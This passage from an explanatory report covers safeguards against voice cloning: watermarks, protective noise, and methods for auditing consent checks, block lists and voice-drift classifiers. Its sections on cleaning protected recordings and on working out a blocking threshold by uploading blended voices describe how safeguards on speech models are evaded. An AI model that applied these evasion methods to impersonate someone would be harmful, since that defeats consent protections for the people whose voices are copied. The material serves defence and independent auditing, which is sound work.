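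A watermark built into downloadable weights also reveals less about a clip's origin than one from a hosted service, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same message. The clip can be traced to the model's developer but not to the person who generated it.

### Marking recordings to show that a model used them

Speakers can also add a watermark to their genuine recordings, and a model trained on them may learn to reproduce the mark along with the voice. Wen and colleagues tested this by training text-to-speech models on marked recordings. The Timbre watermark reappeared in the generated speech with about 100% of its bits correct, but the other watermarks tested did not survive. When a model used a marked recording only as a reference clip, without training on it, the Timbre watermark was lost too.

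A mark that reappeared would be much better evidence of training than David Greene's similarity score, because an actor who happened to sound like him would not produce it. But the broadcaster would have to mark the recordings before anyone collected them, and a developer could clean them before training. In tests with three speech systems, Ding and colleagues had high success against two watermarks designed to survive training.

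### How protective noise works

Protective noise is intended to make the copy fail. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, state the goal formally. The speaker has a recording x and publishes x′ = x + δ, where the noise δ must stay below a fixed limit. If M is the cloning model, H is the person listeners hear and SV is the person speaker verification software recognises, then

H(x′) ≈ H(x), but H(M(x′)) ≠ H(x) and SV(M(x′)) ≠ SV(x)

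The published recording should still sound like the speaker, while a clone made from it should fool neither people nor software.

Random hiss would not achieve this. The protection software searches for noise that moves the recording's speaker embedding, E, as far as possible from its original position. In simplified form, it solves

maximise distance(E(x + δ), E(x)), with the size of δ at most ε

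Raising the limit ε gives stronger protection but makes the noise easier to hear. AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang published in 2023, follows this general approach. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) explains that AntiFake calculates its noise using several models together. This is intended to make the noise work on other models too, since a speaker can't know which model an impersonator will choose.

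Later methods address other weaknesses. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) aims to disrupt the training of a model on someone's recordings, a different task from spoiling a single reference clip. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stand-in model to calculate noise that should work against many speech generators and is meant to withstand training methods designed to tolerate noise. *Enkidu* (2025) describes real-time protection, which could suit calls and live broadcasts.

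Developers also rely on embeddings to screen training data for people on an opt-out list, so noise that moves a protected recording's embedding could keep it from being found and excluded.

### What happens when someone cleans the recording

Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake and two other methods on 25 speakers and up to six cloning models. They measured how often two verification systems accepted clones as the real speaker, using only cases where at least one system had accepted a clone made from the unprotected recording. They then repeated the test after using software to reconstruct clean speech from the protected recordings.

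| Protection | Clones accepted, recording not cleaned | After an existing cleaning method | After the researchers' cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

The ranges show the two verification systems' results. Without cleaning, all three methods stopped most clones, but AntiFake's average combines very different results across models. About 3% of clones passed on YourTTS, while 33% to 46% passed on two models that the noise was not designed against. Speakers face that second situation whenever an impersonator uses a model that the noise's designers did not plan for.

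Cleaning removed most of the protection. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from cleaned recordings also sounded more like the real speakers than clones made from protected ones. Some cruder cleaning methods damaged the voice so much that even fewer clones passed, but an impersonator could try another method.

The researchers also tested a version of the protection software AttackVC that took their cleaning method into account when calculating the noise. With the one cloning model they used in this test, one of the verification systems still accepted more than 80% of the clones.

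A speaker has to choose the protective noise before publishing a recording and can't change it in copies that others have already saved, so an impersonator can keep a copy and wait for better software to remove the noise. The speaker also has to protect every recording, because one short unprotected clip in an old video or a friend's post is enough to clone their voice.

Protective noise may still be worth using for someone who publishes few recordings, since it can defeat a casual cloning attempt with an ordinary tool. Speakers should keep the clean originals, because they may need one to clone their own voice if they lose their speech, or to enrol their voice in a block-list search.

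### Who has to act, and who can check

The methods place the work on different people.

| Method | Who must act | Who can check | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark from a hosted service | The company, for every clip | Anyone it allows to use the detector | Speech from unmarked models, and clips that lose the mark |
| Watermark in open weights | The developer, before release | Anyone with the detector | Speech from altered copies and older unmarked versions |
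| Provenance record | The company, and every site that must preserve the record | Anyone with software that reads the standard | Copies saved or re-recorded without it |
| Watermark in real recordings | The speaker, before publication | The speaker, or an expert with the detector | Cloning from a reference clip, and older recordings |
| Protective noise | The speaker, before publication | The speaker, by trying to clone the result | Older recordings, other people's recordings and cleaned copies |

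Laws such as the EU's AI Act require companies to mark generated speech. The person whose voice is copied usually can't control whether the clone carries a watermark, and depends on a company for access to the detector.

A clip without a mark may still be synthetic. Suppose half of the suspicious clips sent to a newsroom are clones, 60% of clones come from services that use a watermark its staff can check, and 80% of those marks survive. The newsroom would find a mark in 48% of the clones. If there are no false alarms, the chance that an unmarked clip is a clone is

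0.52 / (0.52 + 1) ≈ 34%

Finding a mark is stronger evidence, but only that the speech is synthetic, not that the speaker objected. San Roman and colleagues also warn that someone could forge a watermark on a genuine recording. A politician caught on tape could then cite the mark as proof that the recording is fake.

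## Auditing the safeguards from outside

Most published error rates for voice safeguards come from the companies or researchers who built them. Consumer Reports and others have tested cloning products from outside, but measuring the error rate of a check that rarely fails takes a larger and more careful test. Much of the method for such a test already exists in forensic science and in biometric testing, which measures how well machines recognise people.

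### Putting the claim in writing

A tester can check a claim like "Version 4 of the service, with its consent check and block list running, imitates a listed person in fewer than 1% of attempts that start from a public recording," but "Our safeguards prevent impersonation" is too vague to test. The tester also has to define an attempt. For a consent check, an attempt is one request to create a voice, however many sentences the service then generates with it.

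The tester should write down the claim being tested, the thresholds and the scoring rules before the first attempt and leave a copy with a third party. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying fingerprint, face and other recognition systems, follow a similar principle. The vendor chooses the threshold but can't change it during the test, so the laboratory measures wrongly rejected users, wrongly accepted strangers and deliberate attacks at the same setting. Without a fixed setting, a voice service could use a strict block list when the tester counts missed clones and a lenient one when the tester counts blocked customers.

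### Choosing the speakers

The target speakers should agree in writing to the cloning attempts, and some should agree to join the block list for the test. The tester records each of them at least twice, weeks apart and on different devices, because real impersonators rarely have a recording that matches the enrolled one.

The test also needs sound-alikes, such as siblings, impressionists and the most similar pairs among the volunteers. The audit should include close relatives because a block list may block them by mistake, and it should report their results separately. FIDO advises laboratories to leave out identical twins, which makes sense when the goal is to estimate how a login system treats ordinary users.

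Nobody whose recordings helped to build or tune the system should take part in the tests. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) forbids using such speakers. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, warn that testing on the training speakers gives overly optimistic results. The exception is the test of prompts that name a person, which needs consenting public figures whose recordings are probably in the training data.

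### Covering the five routes

| Route to an imitation | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A user supplies a clip | Tries to clone each target from studio, phone and video recordings, with genuine, replayed and synthetic consent statements | The service produces the target's voice without the target's consent |
| An assistant drifts | Holds long conversations with coughs, traffic noise, interruptions and changes of language | The assistant leaves its approved voice |
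| A prompt names or describes someone | Asks for consenting public figures by name, misspelled name and description | The speech resembles the person more than it does without the prompt |
| A preset resembles a stranger | Searches for similar public figures and plays the preset to people who know them | More than an agreed share of listeners name the same person without a hint |
| Someone alters open weights | Trains the model further on the target's speech and, separately, on unrelated speech | A voice that the developer had removed returns |

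The tester should also switch off one safeguard at a time. Otherwise, for example, a block list can protect the famous people in the test even if the consent check doesn't work, and people who aren't on the list wouldn't have that protection. The tester should submit about as many honest requests as attacks, to measure how many customers the service wrongly blocks.

### Scoring the output

The tester needs software to sort thousands of clips and should use at least two speaker verification networks that the developer did not train or tune against. *MUTE* (2026), which tests a way of protecting recordings from misuse, scores clones with a separate network. It also gives every speech model the same 250 pairs of reference clip and text, which makes the comparison between models fair.

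Each network needs its own threshold. Fan and colleagues used 0.25 for one of their two networks and 0.697 for the other, although both had an equal error rate of just under 2%. A tester who applied 0.5 to both would have been too strict with one and too lenient with the other. The written plan should also specify what happens when the networks disagree.

Errors in the scoring software limit what an audit can prove. If the software wrongly matches 1% of unrelated voices, it will report about 30 false failures in 3,000 attempts, even when the safeguard works perfectly. People therefore need to listen to every apparent failure. They should also listen to a random sample of the apparent successes, because listening tests remain the gold standard, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

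The listeners should know the target's voice but should not be told which clips are synthetic, which service made them or whom the tester was trying to imitate. The clips should include genuine recordings, sound-alikes and strangers. Listeners should first write down anyone the voice reminds them of, and only then compare it with a recording of the target. Fan and colleagues had 20 people judge 40 pairs each, so their 800 ratings reflect the opinions of only 20 people.

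### How many attempts are enough

If a safeguard fails in a proportion p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a tester sees no failures in 300 attempts, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures. Any failures raise the limit.

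| Failures seen | Upper limit after 300 attempts | Upper limit after 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

A good safeguard can also fail a test by chance. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. If it does, the fair response is a larger test, with the rule for extending it written down in advance. To estimate the failure rate rather than just put an upper bound on it, a tester needs to see more failures. ISO/IEC's rule of thumb is that 30 failures put the true rate within 30% of the observed one, at 90% confidence.

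The confidence level matters when comparing claimed failure rates. FIDO requires only 80% confidence, at which n attempts without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.6/n. For 300 attempts, that limit is 0.54%, about half the limit at 95% confidence for the same safeguard.

These formulas assume independent attempts, and ISO/IEC warns that they overstate the certainty of biometric tests. Ten attempts on each of 100 people provide less information than one attempt on each of 1,000, because a voice that causes one failure is likely to cause more. FIDO's smallest test pairs just 25 volunteers with each other to get its 300 comparisons between different people.

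ISO/IEC gives a formula that takes this into account. With n people, m attempts on each, aᵢ failures for person i and an overall failure rate p,

variance of p = [(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / (m²n) − p²] / (n − 1)

Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts on each of 30 people and sees 6 failures, a rate of 2%. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points if the failures involve six different people, but 2 points if they all involve one person. The second result is much less certain, although both tests had 300 attempts and the same failure rate.

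### Finding the worst-protected people

A low average failure rate can hide frequent failures for one person. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to reproduce each of 60 people's voices, and the safeguard fails 30 times, always for the same person. The average failure rate is 0.5%, but that person's is 30%. Lertpetchpun and colleagues reported the closest match as well as the average for a similar reason. The average was below their threshold, but the closest match was above it.

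Biometric researchers have names for people with unusual error rates. A "goat" is someone the system often fails to recognise, so a block list would let many of that person's clones through. A "lamb" is someone other people easily match, so adding a lamb to the list would block many innocent customers. A "wolf" easily matches many other people, so a customer who is a wolf would often be blocked by mistake.

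The audit report should show the results for each person, without names. The tester should also repeat the test on the people who appear worst protected, because some results will be bad by chance. If the safeguards had a true failure rate of 1% for each of 60 people, and each person's voice was tested 100 times, there would still be about a two in three chance that at least one person had four or more failures.

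Testing the same people more times does not show how many others are badly protected. If none of 60 randomly chosen people is badly protected, up to 5% of the population still could be. A company that claims to protect everyone has to test more people.

An audit should also report results separately by language, accent, sex and age. FIDO's optional test for group differences requires a system to wrongly reject fewer than 6% of attempts in each of three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone, with about 50 or more people per group. FIDO suggests that tests of voice systems could also group people by spoken language. The FIDO test counts only wrongful rejections, but a voice audit should also compare missed imitations across groups. FIDO's volunteers are all adults, so an audit that copied its age groups would leave out children.

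The number of attempts needed to test every combination of characteristics grows quickly. Four languages, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups, and showing that the failure rate is at most 1% in each would take 7,200 attempts. With three accents per language, it would take 21,600. Most testers will have to report results for each characteristic separately and investigate further where a group has a high failure rate.

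### Letting testers adapt

A fixed set of attempts to get past a safeguard is useful for comparing two services or two versions of the same service. But the developer can tune the safeguard to a set it has seen, and a real impersonator doesn't stop after the first refusal. FIDO notes that the rate at which a biometric system accepts random strangers doesn't measure how well it resists a dedicated attack. ISO/IEC's biometric standard excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system from its scope.

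An adaptive tester uses each refusal to plan the next attempt. If the service rejects a politician's clip, the tester might raise the clip's pitch, add noise, blend in another voice or submit a synthetic consent statement. This finds weaknesses that nobody thought to test for in the fixed set.

FIDO's rules for attacks are a useful starting point. The laboratory tries 14 types of attack, and the system must pass on each, so a good result on 13 can't hide a failure on the last. At the stricter level for login systems, each type may succeed in up to 7% of attempts. That would be generous for a voice service that allowed retries. If each attempt succeeded independently 7% of the time, someone with five attempts would have a 30% chance of success:

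1 − 0.93^5 ≈ 30%

Adaptive testing can also run for a fixed time. InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* reports that an accredited laboratory spent 40 days trying to feed false data into iProov's face-checking system and found no successful method. Such a result can't give a failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample. The audit report should give the testers' time, skills and access, the number of attempts, and the successful attack that took the fewest resources.

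### GPT-4o as an exercise

To check OpenAI's claim that its system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from GPT-4o's approved voice, an auditor would need:

- The number of clips in each language. OpenAI pooled its results for languages other than English, in a sample that covered about 20 languages. If it had tested 300 deviations spread evenly across 20 languages and caught them all, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1% overall but 18% for any single language. Recordings from its outside testers had already revealed differences between languages in the classifier's performance.
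- The definition of "meaningful". If there were 200 deviations and OpenAI set aside 20 as too short or too slight, the classifier could catch 100% of the rest while missing 10% of the total. The definition must also not depend on the classifier's own score, or the claim would be true automatically.
- The threshold, and how much audio the classifier uses for each decision. Together these determine how much of the wrong voice a user hears.
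- The mix of cases, including how many were gradual drift. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests with synthetic user speech might miss background noise and people talking over each other.
- The raw scores. If the threshold was 0.55 and no deviation scored above 0.30, the classifier had plenty of room. If several scored 0.54, a slightly different set of clips would probably have produced misses.
- The version tested. Only the last of four rounds of outside testing used the real phone app.

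The auditor could then run a new test. Real deviations are too rare to collect 300 in every language, so the auditor would have to create some, for example by splicing a consenting user's voice into the assistant's speech before the classifier receives it. ISO/IEC requires separate results for artificial and real samples. The auditor would also need a separate test with long, noisy conversations to measure how often the model leaves its approved voice.

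### A standard in preparation

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a project registered in May 2026, covers part of this topic. It will set out how to test the software that biometric systems use to detect deepfakes. The proposal mentions forged voices and describes evaluation standards in this area as "notably lacking".

The standard would help test whether a bank's voice login can detect a clone, but not whether a speech model refuses to make one. Its methods might still suit the liveness check in a consent procedure.

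### Whether to publish the thresholds

An audit is hard to check without the thresholds. ISO/IEC requires reporting them, and Morrison and colleagues want experts to describe their test data clearly enough for a second expert to review it. Publishing a threshold would also make it easier to notice if a company relaxed its check after the audit because customers complained.

The objection to publishing a threshold is that it gives impersonators a target. Someone with the same embedding network could alter a politician's clip at home until it scored 0.55, just under a limit of 0.56, and upload only that version. Much of the danger comes from knowing the network, since the threshold is of little use without it.

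Keeping a service's blocking threshold secret protects less than it seems to, because users can work out the threshold from which clips the service refuses. Suppose an impersonator can blend a politician's voice with a stranger's in any proportion. If the service blocks an equal blend, the impersonator next tries 25% of the politician's voice. If the service accepts it, the impersonator tries 75%. Each upload halves the remaining range, so seven uploads locate the threshold to within one percentage point. Limiting the number of attempts would slow this search, whether or not the threshold is public.

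Confidential access is a reasonable compromise for a hosted service. When FIDO's laboratories test software remotely, the vendor supplies a copy that only the laboratory controls during the test, and the vendor can't keep the volunteers' data. A voice company could give an auditor its network, thresholds and raw scores in the same way. The auditor would publish the claim, the definitions, the number of people and attempts, and the error rates for each group. If the speech model is too large to run elsewhere, the company could set up an isolated copy on its own servers and let the auditor keep the logs.

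The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the network file, the threshold and a long random number before the test. The hash would not reveal the threshold, but months later the auditor could recompute it from the settings the company hands over to confirm that they have not changed. Without the random number, if the network is public, anyone could find the threshold by trying every plausible value until the hash matched.

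The public would still have to trust an auditor whom the company probably pays. The contract should let the auditor publish bad results without the company's approval, and let a second auditor examine the same data. Confidentiality helps much less with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can test it privately as often as they like.
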